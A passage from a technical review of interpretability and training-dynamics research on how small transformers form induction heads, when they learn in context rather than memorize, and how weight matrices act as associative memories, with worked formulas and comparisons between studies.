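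The conference version replaces this experiment with a better one. Edelman and colleagues trained some networks only on doubly stochastic chains, in which every row and every column of the transition matrix sums to one. All states are then equally common in the long run, so the unigram strategy is no better than uniform guessing. They trained other networks on a mixture of 75% doubly stochastic chains and 25% chains whose rows are all identical, for which unigrams are optimal. They compared the two groups after equal numbers of doubly stochastic sequences, so the mixture-trained networks had always seen a third more data. The mixture-trained networks still took longer to reach a low loss on the original distribution.

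Edelman and colleagues also describe a four-state version in a blog post about the paper. For each of ten seeds, the two networks saw the same doubly stochastic sequences, and the delay appeared in the average over seeds. The extra sequences did slightly lower the final loss of the networks trained on the mixture, though.

The networks trained only on doubly stochastic chains had one drop in loss instead of two. They skipped the unigram stage but still formed an induction head and predicted well on the full range of chains. A network can therefore reach the bigram solution without first learning the unigram solution.

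It is harder to say whether the unigram solution hinders learning of the bigram solution. The second experiment rules out the simplest version of the objection that the data became easier, since it added the extra sequences to the same doubly stochastic ones. But when all rows are identical, matching on the current token discards most of the evidence about the next token, so a network predicts these extra sequences better by ignoring the current token. They therefore push training away from the induction head, even in a network that has not yet learned to count tokens. The extra sequences also take up a quarter of each batch, so the network makes a third more updates for the same number of doubly stochastic sequences. Under plain gradient descent, the smaller share of each batch and the additional updates would roughly cancel, but AdamW rescales its steps according to recent gradients, so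 they may not cancel here.

The experiment shows that adding data for which unigrams are optimal delays the induction head. To test whether the learned unigram solution itself causes the delay, an experiment would have to keep the data fixed and change only whether the network passes through that solution. In one version of the abstract, Edelman and colleagues say that simpler solutions delay the final one, but in the full conference paper they say that the unigram solution "may delay" it, which seems about right.

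Another result suggests that unigrams can't fully explain the plateau. With eight states, the unigram and uniform strategies are hard to tell apart, and Edelman and colleagues needed sequences of 200 tokens to see a separate unigram stage. But they report a plateau before the final drop with the shorter sequences too.

### Chains of higher order

For a chain of order 2, the best strategy is to count trigrams, or runs of three tokens. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer networks with three heads per layer on such chains, with three states and 200 tokens per sequence. Training had four stages, in which the predictions were closest first to uniform guessing, then to unigrams, then bigrams, then trigrams. The loss again showed long plateaus and sudden drops. The reported learning rate was a thousand times larger than for bigrams, so the stage lengths in the two tasks aren't comparable.

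In the preprint, networks with a single head per layer never did better than the bigram strategy on this task. But single-headed networks learned such chains when Rajaraman and colleagues trained them for longer, as the conference version acknowledges in a footnote. The bigram stage was therefore another plateau rather than a limit of the architecture. The number of heads still matters, since networks with enough heads learned the task much sooner.

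Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, replicated the stages and examined how the heads divide the work. They used second-order chains with five states, sequences of 32 tokens and a simplified disentangled transformer. Its first layer had two heads, each with a freely trainable attention weight for every pair of positions. They trained it with Adam for about 16,000 updates, using batches of 128 sequences.

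At first, both heads in layer 1 spread their attention over all earlier tokens. Both then shifted their attention to the previous token, and the network behaved like a bigram predictor. It stayed on this plateau until one head shifted to the token two places back, which turned the network into a trigram predictor. Varre and colleagues report the same behaviour in more general attention-only transformers. In another run, on chains of order 3, the test loss plateaued at the unigram, bigram and trigram losses before approaching the 4-gram loss.

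It isn't obvious why the model should learn to use the previous token first. Varre and colleagues point out that when the transition probabilities are drawn from a uniform prior, the most recent token is no more important than the one before it. A predictor that matched only the token two places back would be a counterpart of the bigram predictor. They also prove that simpler strategies of both kinds lie near points where the gradient vanishes. This helps explain why training pauses, but not why it pauses at one kind rather than the other.

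### Other networks and missing stages

Edelman and colleagues found that, on three-state Markov chains, adding MLPs to the two-layer network made training slightly noisier but left the stages intact. The simplified transformer of Varre and colleagues, however, has no separate stage of uniform guessing. It outputs a weighted average of the tokens it attends to, without a final softmax, so uniform attention already gives the unigram prediction.

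The minimal model of Edelman and colleagues is a less clear case. In the preprint, they report that it spent "significantly less time, if any" at the unigram solution, even though the model could represent that solution. In the conference version, the minimal model instead has a softmax over the positional weights in layer 1, and they report two stages like those of the transformer. The starting values and the learning rate also changed between the versions, so it is unclear which change produced the unigram stage. But a small network that can represent the unigram solution evidently doesn't have to pause at it during training.

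All these experiments draw a fresh chain for every sequence. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises Edelman and colleagues for assuming unlimited data in this way and for not exploring how well the networks perform under a different prior. The first point is fair, since networks trained on a finite pool of chains can also memorize them. The second is only partly fair, because the networks trained on doubly stochastic chains were tested on sequences from a much broader set of chains.

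### The same predictions from different mechanisms

Comparing a network's predictions with those of a strategy shows approximately what the network computes on the test sequences, but not how it computes it.

In the minimal model, if all the entries of W are equal, layer 2 responds in the same way whatever token layer 1 has retrieved, so the output depends only on token counts. The predictions would be identical whether layer 1 attended to the previous token, the current token or every token equally. A previous-token head could therefore form during the unigram stage without changing the distance to the unigram strategy.

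Conversely, one mechanism can produce both strategies. A network with the circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues could pass from the unigram to the bigram stage just by increasing how much a match adds to the attention score. In between, its predictions would mix the two strategies, and labelling them by the nearest one would make the change look more abrupt than it was. The attention maps suggest that more than this happens in the transformer, since layer 1 also changes.

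A low final loss also doesn't imply that a model has an induction head. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes work showing that a single layer of Mamba, an architecture that processes a sequence step by step without attention, can implement the add-one formula for Markov chains. It can therefore make the same Bayesian prediction without either of the two heads. For transformers, Rajaraman and colleagues note that representing the order-k frequencies doesn't strictly require an order-k induction head, although all the constructions they consider use one.

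*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), which studies networks trained on a finite mixture of Markov chains, defines each phase as a range of experimental conditions in which a predefined algorithm explains the network's behaviour. Identifying a phase therefore doesn't require knowing the network's circuits, but showing that an induction head has formed requires evidence from inside the network. The attention maps provide some of that evidence.

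The attention maps can mislead about timing, though. If layer 1 has not yet learned to copy each token's predecessor, the layer 2 map will look wrong even if layer 2's own weights are already right. Edelman and colleagues mention this problem in the preprint. Layer 2 clearly learns first in the minimal model, but they concede that the evidence for the same order in the full transformer is less clear. The maps alone can't show which layer learned first, because the layer 2 map changes at the second drop whether layer 2 learned its part then or earlier.

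## Experiments that vary the training data: when in-context learning wins over memorization

Edelman and colleagues drew a new Markov chain for every sequence, so memorizing chains could not help their networks. But both in-context and in-weights learning help in predicting language. To find out which properties of the data favor each, researchers train networks on data that a network can predict either from the current sequence or from memory. They then change one property at a time and test which kind of learning the network uses.

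### Handwritten characters with fixed labels

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on images from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and ended with a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. This is an item-label task, but each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels.

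In a "bursty" sequence, three of the eight images showed the same character as the last image, so the network could also look up the answer in the sequence. A second character also appeared three times, so guessing the most frequent label was unreliable. In the other sequences the characters were random, and usually only memorization helped.

Two tests distinguished in-context learning from memorization. The in-context test used two characters absent from training and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so chance accuracy was 50%. The in-weights test used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the last character out of the earlier pairs. Chance accuracy on this test was usually 1 in 1,600.

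| Change in the training data | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | Rises | Falls |
| More classes (characters), from 100 to 12,800 | Rises | Falls |
| More variation among the images of a class | Rises | Falls |
| More unequal class frequencies | Falls | Rises for common classes, except at the most extreme skew |

Chan and colleagues rotated and mirrored the characters to get 12,800 classes. In another experiment, they gave each class several possible labels and chose one per sequence, which also raised in-context accuracy. The effect of variation within a class surprised them, because such variation makes the images harder to recognize. It apparently interfered with memorization more than with matching one image to another.

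In most experiments, changes that improved in-context learning weakened memorization, and vice versa. Zipfian frequencies, where the class of rank r appears in proportion to 1/r^s, were the exception. At s = 1, networks memorized the ten most common classes and still did well on the in-context test. Those ten make up about 29% of draws from the 12,800 classes, compared with 0.08% when all classes are equally common. Networks did not memorize the rare classes at any value of s. Word frequencies in English also roughly follow s = 1, though Chan and colleagues call the agreement a coincidence and expect the best value to depend on the training setup.

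Because these experiments vary the training data directly, they show that the data distribution causes the difference, but it is less clear which aspect of the distribution matters. Adding classes, for example, also makes each class rarer. Chan and colleagues compared networks after equal numbers of exposures per class and found that memorization was still slower with 1,600 classes, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. The effect of burstiness is harder to interpret, because replacing bursty sequences with random ones makes looking up the answer less useful and memorizing it more useful. Architecture also matters, since recurrent networks of the same size never beat chance on the in-context test.

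### A smaller network with the same behaviour

A 12-layer transformer is too complicated to show what happens inside. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced the main effects with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a three-layer MLP that classifies the last item. The images became random vectors. Each of K classes has a centre μ_k, and an item x from that class is

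x = (μ_k + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

where η is random noise and ε sets the variation within the class. Each class has one of 32 fixed labels. A sequence contains eight item-label pairs and then the target, the item to classify.

More classes, more noise and more copies of the target's class in the sequence all favoured in-context learning. Zipfian class frequencies with s = 1 again allowed both in-context learning and memorization. If some sequences did not guarantee an example of the target's class, however, the network always ended up memorizing. Reddy points out that looking up the label can't minimize the loss on such data. Chan and colleagues found strong in-context learning with 10% non-bursty sequences, but they also saw it decline during some runs, so longer training might have led to memorization there too.

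Reddy suggests that memorization and in-context learning develop independently in a network, at different speeds, and that whichever succeeds first brings the loss close to zero, leaving little error for the other to learn from. More classes and more noise slow memorization, and extra copies of the target's class speed up in-context learning.

### Does the induction head cause the jump in accuracy?

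To study the timing, Reddy mixed in sequences made entirely of new classes, which sped up in-context learning. Accuracy on new classes first rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100%. Reddy followed four quantities, each averaged over 1,000 test sequences:

- how much tokens attended to the previous token in layer 1
- how much the target attended to the correct label in layer 2
- how often the network predicted one of the labels in the sequence
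- how much the target attended to all the labels in the sequence together

The first two measure the previous-token head and the induction head, and both rose sharply at the jump. The other two rose during the slow phase, when the network was learning to guess among the eight labels in the sequence instead of all 32, which raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. The curves from six random seeds were very similar.

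That the heads form at the same time as the jump doesn't prove that they cause it. Reddy therefore built a reduced model whose attention layers can do little except form an induction head. Before the softmax, its attention scores from position i to position j are

layer 1: β₁ if j = i − 1, and 0 otherwise

layer 2: α(b_j · c_i) + β₂ if i − j is odd, and α(b_j · c_i) otherwise

Here c_i is the content of token i, and b_j is what layer 1 has copied to position j. These symbols are unrelated to those in the smoothing formula of D'Angelo and colleagues. A large β₁ produces a previous-token head. A large α makes the target attend to positions where layer 1 has copied a similar item. Items and labels alternate, so β₂ draws the target's attention to labels in general.

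The jump still occurred with β₂ fixed at zero, so it doesn't require general attention to labels. The remaining model, with β₁, α and a fully trainable classifier, reproduced all the effects of the data that Reddy found in the full network. This is much better evidence than the timing alone that the induction head drives the jump.

The number of parameters in "Reddy's model" depends on the version. The two-parameter version has β₁ and α, and the three-parameter version adds β₂. Neither count includes the classifier's weights. A further simplification also has three parameters, but its third is ξ, which stands for the whole classifier.

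### A plateau and then a cliff

The version with ξ is simple enough to write down its loss. Let L be the total number of labels and N the number of pairs in the sequence, all with different labels. Then

y = α e^β₁ / (e^β₁ + N)

z = ξ (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

z′ = ξ e^y / (e^y + 2N)

loss = ln[1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′)]

The fraction in the first line is the share of attention that a label gives to its own item in layer 1. It determines y, the score of the correct label in layer 2. The correct label's lead, in logits, is z over the other labels in the sequence and z′ over labels outside the sequence. ξ measures how well the classifier can tell labels apart.

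Suppose that L = 32 and N = 8, and that all three parameters start at zero. The loss is ln 32, or 3.47. Changing α has no effect while ξ is zero, because z and z′ are both multiples of ξ. Changing β₁ has no effect while α is zero. Only ξ has a gradient, and it is small:

∂loss/∂ξ = −(L − N) / [L(2N + 1)] = −0.044

So ξ grows first, and slowly. While y is zero, z is also zero, and the network can't distinguish the correct label from the other seven in the sequence. In this phase it guesses among those eight labels, so growth in ξ alone can't take the loss below ln 8, or about 2.08.

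The formula gives these losses for two values of ξ:

| Attention parameters | Loss at ξ = 1 | Loss at ξ = 34 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 3.42 | 2.42 |
| α = 5, β₁ = 0 | 3.38 | 1.26 |
| α = 5, β₁ = 4 | 2.68 | Almost 0 |

Raising α to 5 hardly changes the loss when the classifier is weak, but cuts it by about half when the classifier is strong, even though the correct label still gets only 10% of the attention. The three parts multiply each other's effects, and two of them act through exponentials. So once ξ is large, a small increase in α steepens the gradient for β₁, which in turn makes α more useful. Reddy describes the resulting sharp drop in loss as going off a cliff.

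The formula also predicts trouble learning when L = N, because every sequence then contains every label. Guessing among the labels in the sequence is no better than guessing among all labels, and ξ has no gradient at the start either. In a test with eight labels, only two of six runs found the in-context solution, and the other four converged slowly to a worse one. The full network also learned reliably only when L was larger than N.

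Here an easy strategy seems to help the induction head form because it trains the classifier first. Edelman and colleagues found almost the opposite with Markov chains, where networks learned sooner if token frequencies carried no information. The tasks differ in too many ways to say why the results differ. The formula leaves out noise from the items and from random batches. Reddy also notes that a language model whose embedding and unembedding share weights might not need the slow phase.

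### Speed or capacity

More classes favour in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue that in their network this is due to the speed of memorization rather than a lack of room to memorize the classes, another possible explanation. They used K random items, each with one of two labels, and each sequence listed 100 item-label pairs. Each token held both an item and its label, so the network needed only one attention layer and no previous-token head.

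Networks memorized when K was well below about 10,000 and learned in context when it was well above. Near the threshold, different random seeds ended in one solution or the other, with few in between. Nguyen and Reddy explain this with a simplified model in which an MLP memorizes, an attention head looks up the label, and the output adds their logits. The head has two parameters, β for how sharply it matches items and w for how strongly it passes on the label. Early in training, with N pairs per sequence, they follow

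dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

Here c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, and c₂ lies between 0 and 1. At first the MLP performs at chance, so c₁ is 0.5. Once it gives the right label a probability of 99%, c₁ is 0.01, and the common factor in both equations is fifty times smaller. Memorization thus holds back in-context learning only by removing the errors that would drive it. With more items, memorization takes longer and the attention head has time to form, even if the MLP could eventually store every item.

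The time the head needs to form depends exponentially on its starting values, which explains the split between seeds. Nguyen and Reddy leave open that capacity limits could matter in other cases, and their theory includes a measure of whether speed or capacity decides the outcome in a given architecture.

### Markov chains from a finite pool

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues make memorization possible in the Markov-chain task. They draw a fixed pool of 4 to 2,048 ten-state chains and generate every 512-token training sequence from a chain in the pool. A two-layer transformer can then predict the next token either from counts within the sequence or by identifying which chain in the pool produced it.

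Both approaches can use single tokens or pairs, so there are four strategies. The two counting strategies are the in-context unigram and bigram predictors. The two retrieval strategies weight each chain in the pool by how likely the observed tokens or transitions are under that chain. They then use these weights to average the chains' predictions for what follows the current token.

The earlier example, A B A B B A B A, shows the difference. Suppose the pool has two chains, equally likely in advance. One switches state with probability 0.8 at every step, and the other with probability 0.5.

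| Strategy | What it uses | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram counting | Four of the eight tokens are B | 0.50 |
| Bigram counting | B followed A three times out of three | 0.80 |
| Unigram retrieval | Both chains make A and B equally common, so each keeps weight 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Bigram retrieval | Six switches in seven transitions give the first chain weight 0.87 | 0.76 |

Bigram retrieval is the best of the four when the sequence comes from a chain in the pool. When the chain is outside the pool, bigram retrieval can fail badly, and it does worse on longer sequences because the extra evidence concentrates the weight on the closest chain in the pool, whereas counting keeps getting more accurate.

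Park and colleagues used two tests to identify which strategy a network was using. They shuffled the tokens, which should hurt only predictors that use pairs. They also checked whether the network's predictions for a new chain were closer to the training pool than to another random pool of the same size. For a finer measure, they fitted a weighted average of the four strategies to the network's predictions, and the fit was almost perfect.

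Networks trained on small pools of chains used retrieval, while those trained on large pools used counting. Among networks trained for 839 steps, the error on new chains fell abruptly once the pool reached about 64 chains. Networks always learned to use pairs, given enough training and a large enough pool. Changing only the context length could also change which strategy best described the network.

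With pools of intermediate size, the network passed through several strategies. With 64 chains in the pool, it moved from unigram to bigram counting, then drifted towards bigram retrieval after about 1,000 steps. Its error on the training chains fell smoothly throughout, but its error on new chains rose again. The weights fitted only on training chains predicted this rise. Park and colleagues could also reconstruct the pool's transition matrices from the MLP during the retrieval phase, but not during bigram counting. This suggests the change took place inside the network and wasn't just a product of the fit.

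When the chains had only two states, bigram counting almost never appeared, even with 2,048 training chains. Park and colleagues attribute this to how easily the network can store such small transition matrices. But 2,048 chains also cover the possible two-state chains quite densely, so retrieval and counting make similar predictions. This result is therefore weaker evidence about memorization than the others.

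### Memorizing positions instead of tokens

Instead of memorizing or forming an induction head, a network can learn the answer's position if it tends to be the same. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences in which a trigger token appears twice and the network must repeat the token that followed it the first time. Each sequence has ℓ irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and ℓ more between the first output and the second trigger. With ℓ = 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network that learns to copy position 5 from position 9 makes no mistakes in training but fails when the two gaps differ.

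Varying ℓ between sequences weakens this shortcut. Each value of ℓ calls for a separate link between two positions, whereas the link from a trigger to the token after its earlier occurrence is the same for all of them. Kawata and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the probability of ℓ. If ℓ is always 3, R is 1. If ℓ is spread evenly from 3 to 8, R is 0.27. The network learns the induction mechanism when R is below a threshold and the shortcut when it is above one. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to one over the number of different triggers, because the triggers share the training signal for the induction mechanism.

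The theorem covers a single attention layer that already receives each token's predecessor and is trained with one large gradient step per matrix, so it explains how training leads a network to match by content or by position, but not how a previous-token head forms. Kawata and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers in the ordinary way. More varied gaps in the training data again improved results on unequal gaps, though the change was less sharp than in the one-layer network.

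### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps. Every training sequence was bursty, so the network could always find the answer in the context. In-context accuracy rose and then fell, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased. The training loss kept improving, so it did not reveal the drop in in-context accuracy.

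This happened at every depth they tried, and also when vectors from a language model's vocabulary replaced the images. More classes gave a higher peak and a slower decline. Zipfian frequencies with s = 1 delayed the peak, but at s = 2 in-context learning never appeared. Moderate L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, seemed to stop the decline. It worked on the MLPs or the image encoder but not on the attention layers alone. This fits the simulations of Nguyen and Reddy, where in-context learning faded when they penalized the attention head more heavily than the MLP.

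In Reddy's two-layer network, by contrast, in-context learning didn't fade. Reddy suggests that larger networks may slowly memorize their training data.

The effect of width is also unsettled. In the image task, wider networks kept in-context learning for longer. Width reliably helped networks that could only memorize, but not those that could only learn in context, so Singh and colleagues inferred that the two strategies compete less for space in a wider network. But when Park and colleagues made their network four times wider, bigram counting required a pool sixteen times larger, which they suggest is because a wider network memorizes the pool sooner. Both explanations are plausible but predict opposite effects, and neither group tested its explanation on the other's task.

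### Strategies that compete and share parts

According to Park and colleagues, in-context learning fades because retrieval predicts the training chains slightly better than counting does, which lowers the training loss. But this doesn't explain why in-context learning appears first. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. Each sequence had two image-label pairs followed by a query, the image to classify. The images came from 12,800 classes.

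By the end of training, the network had memorized which label belongs to which character, but it used this knowledge only to choose among the labels in the sequence. Its accuracy was barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the sequence, but it was almost always right when that label was present but next to the wrong image. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. They also swapped the two labels in the sequence to see which strategy the network was using. It gave the swapped label early in training and the memorized one at the end.

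Layer 2 does nearly the same thing in both strategies, attending to a label and copying it, but layer 1 changes. During in-context learning, layer 1's heads attend to the previous token, so each label's position also holds the image before it. Later, they attend to their own position, and layer 2 matches the query to the label itself.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between points in training. Replacing layer 2 with its final version hardly changed the network's behaviour at any point after the phase change. Freezing layer 1 stopped the behaviour from changing. This is stronger evidence than an attention map because it shows which weights produce the switch.

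They then tested whether the shared layer helps in-context learning form. On data with new label assignments in every sequence, where memorization is useless, a network trained from scratch stayed on a long plateau. In-context learning appeared sooner when the network also had another way to solve the task. Initializing layer 2 with its weights from the end of the ordinary run removed most of the delay.

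But the earlier in-context phase might have made that layer useful. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues took layer 2 from networks trained only on data that in-context learning can't solve. It still helped if taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training, but not earlier or later. Once a network had fully learned the memorizing strategy, switching it to data that allowed both strategies never produced in-context learning.

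These results support a sequence in which layer 2 begins to form because both strategies need it, the previous-token heads in layer 1 complete the faster strategy, and the slower one eventually takes over layer 1. Singh and colleagues reproduce this with a small model that learns four vectors, a, b, c and d, by gradient descent on

loss = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + λ‖a⊗d‖²

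The starred vectors are the correct values, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The vectors b and c stand for the shared layer 2, while a and d stand for the two uses of layer 1. The last term penalizes using layer 1 in both ways at once. A positive μ means the in-context strategy alone can't bring the loss to zero. In simulations with 20 entries in a and 160 in d, a grows first and later returns almost to zero.

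The formula assumes competition and sharing, so reproducing the curves isn't strong evidence by itself. But it did usefully predict that the faster strategy should last if μ were zero. Singh and colleagues reasoned that looking up a label is at a disadvantage because the matching image in the sequence is usually a different drawing of the character from the query. When they used the same drawing for both, in-context learning persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, although it had not fully faded in the ordinary run there either. An exact match within a sequence therefore helps in-context learning last, while Chan and colleagues found that variation across sequences helps it emerge.

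Nguyen and Reddy disagree with Singh and colleagues about whether in-context learning and memorization share parts. Nguyen and Reddy treat them as separate circuits that interact only through the remaining errors. Their networks have an MLP that can memorize from the last item alone. The small network of Singh and colleagues has no MLP, so what it memorizes has to act through the attention heads that in-context learning also uses. The tests also differ. Nguyen and Reddy used two labels and 100 pairs, so practically every sequence contained both labels, and they could not have distinguished context-constrained memorization from ordinary memorization. Both accounts may be right about their own networks, and a transformer with attention and MLPs in every layer could share some parts between the two strategies and keep others separate.

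## Weight matrices as associative memories: probing and freezing experiments

Swapping layers between points in training shows which weights switch a network from one strategy to another, but not what those weights contain. To find out, Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, a collection of paired vectors stored as a single sum. They can then write down which pairs each matrix of an induction head should hold and check, at any point in training, how many of them it holds.

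### Storing pairs in a matrix

Let u_i be the input vectors and v_j the output vectors. The memory is

W = Σ α_ij v_j u_iᵀ

where α_ij is the strength of the link from i to j. Each term v_j u_iᵀ is an outer product, a matrix that turns u_i into v_j if u_i has length one, and turns any vector perpendicular to u_i into zero. If the input vectors all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same holds for the output vectors, then v_jᵀ W u_i gives back exactly α_ij.

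Suppose that "b" should follow "a" and "s" should follow "t". Take u_a = (1, 0), u_t = (0, 1), v_b = (0.6, 0.8) and v_s = (0.8, −0.6), with both strengths equal to 1. The sum of the two outer products is a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying it by u_a gives v_b = (0.6, 0.8), so the score of "b" is 1 and the score of "s" is 0.

In d dimensions, only d vectors can be perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. If the d entries of each vector are random with variance 1/d, its length is close to one, and the dot product of two such vectors is typically of order 1/√d, or 0.09 for d = 128. These overlaps add noise. If u_a and u_t have a dot product of 0.1 and v_b and v_s one of 0.05, the scores for the input "a" become

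score of "b" = 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.005

score of "s" = 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15

The right answer still wins easily. But every further pair adds a product of two overlaps, of order 1/d, with a random sign. With n pairs, these products add up to noise of about √n/d. The strongest of n wrong answers gets about √(2 log n) times that, and it overtakes the right answer when

d² = 2n log n

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, prove that this estimate is exact for large random embeddings. If d² is above the threshold, some matrix almost certainly retrieves all n pairs, and if it is below, almost certainly none does. They also prove that the plain sum with equal strengths works if d² exceeds 8n log n. The factor of four makes sense because the correct scores in the plain sum fluctuate as much as the wrong ones, and the weakest correct score must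 still exceed the highest wrong score it competes with. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, find that the best matrix avoids this problem by raising each correct score just above the level the wrong scores reach.

For d = 128, these formulas give about 1,160 pairs for the best matrix and 350 for the plain sum. These numbers are rough because Giorlandino and colleagues report that real matrices approach the limit slowly as d grows. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that the limit would be 128 pairs if the embeddings were perfectly perpendicular. Letting the embeddings overlap therefore adds noise but allows the matrix to store many more pairs. The task of Bietti and colleagues has 65 characters, well below any of these limits.

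### How gradient descent writes the pairs

Consider a model that predicts the next token from the current one through a single matrix W. Let e_z be the fixed embedding of token z and o_k the fixed output vector of token k, so that the logit of k is o_kᵀ W e_z. The derivative of this logit with respect to W is the outer product o_k e_zᵀ. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is the predicted probability of k, minus 1 if k is the actual next token. Averaged over all the data, the gradient is

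Σ_z Σ_k p(z) [p̂(k | z) − p(k | z)] o_k e_zᵀ

where p̂ is the model's prediction and p the true probability. Every step of gradient descent therefore adds or subtracts multiples of o_k e_zᵀ, and W keeps the form of an associative memory. A random starting matrix hardly matters in high dimensions, because its scores are close to zero. This is the first lemma of Bietti and colleagues.

If "u" always follows "q" and W starts at zero, the initial predicted probability of each of the 65 characters after "q" is 1/65. A gradient step of size η strengthens the link from "q" to "u" by η p(q) × 64/65 and weakens each other link from "q" by η p(q)/65. The loss is convex in W, so every local minimum is global, and with suitable step sizes the predictions approach the true probabilities.

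Inside a transformer, however, the input to a matrix is usually a sum of several vectors, and most of them may be irrelevant. The second lemma deals with this case. Suppose that there are N equally common answers and that W again starts at zero. The first step gives

W = (η/N) Σ_k o_k (μ_k − μ)ᵀ

where μ_k is the average input when the answer is k, and μ is the average over all inputs. Anything equally present whatever the answer is cancels out. For example, let the input be e_k + p_t, where k is the answer and p_t is the vector of a random position. The average positional vector is the same in μ_k and μ, so only the token embeddings remain. After this one step, the right answer has a logit of about η/N and the others are of order η/N². The cancellation is exact only with infinite data.

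A weight matrix W is linear, so it maps the sum of two token embeddings, e_i + e_j, to W e_i + W e_j. Training therefore can't make its output for a pair of tokens unrelated to its outputs for each token alone. That requires a nonlinear component, such as an MLP.

### An induction head made of three sums

In the Shakespeare task of Bietti and colleagues, most characters follow global bigrams, but the character after a trigger changes from sequence to sequence. The triggers can be fixed throughout training or redrawn for each sequence. From a trigger's second appearance on, a two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted the character after it with over 99% accuracy for fixed triggers and 95% for random ones. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

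The head in layer 2 responded only to the trigger tokens when the triggers were fixed, but to any repeated character when they were random. Layer 2 therefore seems to store a list of the tokens it should match, as one would expect of a memory.

To locate the memories, Bietti and colleagues simplified the network until each trained matrix had one job. They froze the embeddings, the positional vectors, both the value and output matrices of layer 1, and the value matrix of layer 2. A frozen random matrix turns a vector into a new one that is nearly perpendicular to the original. After layer 1 has copied "a" to the next position, the copy therefore can't be confused with an "a" at that position itself. Write e_k′ for token k after copying by layer 1, and e_k″ for token k after the value matrix of layer 2. The induction head then needs these three sums:

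| Matrix | What it should contain | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer key matrix | Σ_t p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ | Links each position to the one before |
| Second-layer key matrix | Σ_k e_k (e_k′)ᵀ, over possible triggers | Links a trigger to positions that it precedes |
| Second-layer output matrix | Σ_k o_k (e_k″)ᵀ, over all tokens | Turns an attended token into a prediction of that token |

These sums carry out the same steps as the matrices that Edelman and colleagues wrote out, and here too the attention scores have to be large. If the previous token had a score of 1 and the other 255 tokens had scores of 0, the previous token would get only about 1% of the attention, so the key matrices have to be multiplied by a large number.

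A fourth trained matrix, a linear feed-forward layer after layer 2, can hold the global bigrams:

Σ_ij log π(j | i) o_j e_iᵀ

where π(j | i) is the global probability that j follows i. Its output and that of the induction head are added together. With fixed triggers, this causes no conflict, because the feed-forward matrix can simply leave the triggers out. With random triggers, any character may or may not be a trigger, and the network has to weigh two predictions. Bietti and colleagues found that it mostly followed the induction head, unless the retrieved character was already among the top global predictions.

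Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, calculate this balance. If the sums have strength 1, the head can raise a logit by at most 1, because its contribution is an attention weight. A global probability of 0.1 contributes log 0.1, or −2.3. The head would then rarely outweigh global knowledge, so they strengthen the output matrix. They also remark that global knowledge in this construction only suppresses tokens, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive. But adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax, so lowering the logits of rare tokens has the same effect as raising those of common ones.

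### Which matrix learns first

Because the target sums are known, Bietti and colleagues could score each matrix during training. For their recall probe, they applied the matrix to each input vector and counted how often the correct output vector scored highest. For the feed-forward matrix, they measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the global bigram distribution.

To study the induction head alone, they removed the feed-forward layer and trained only on predictable trigger outputs, with five random triggers per sequence. They then froze some matrices until iteration 300 and observed what the others could learn without them:

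- The two key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its links.
- The output matrix learned its links even while both key matrices were still random, though the network's accuracy stayed low.
- The second-layer key matrix learned more easily with the first-layer one frozen than the other way round.

The output matrix can learn while attention is still spread evenly over the whole sequence. Once a trigger has appeared before, the correct output is certain to be in the sequence, while any other character may be absent. The average over the sequence therefore contains a little more of the correct output than of other characters, and the averaging in the second lemma recovers this difference. The difference isn't enough for good predictions, because many other characters are also present.

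The freezing experiments support an order in which the output matrix learns first, then the second-layer keys, then the first-layer keys. The evidence is strongest for the first step, because the key matrices fail to learn without it. For the two key matrices, the experiments show only that this order is easier than the reverse. Training both together seemed to work better than either order, possibly because each improves the signal for the other. Edelman and colleagues' minimal model also learned its second layer first.

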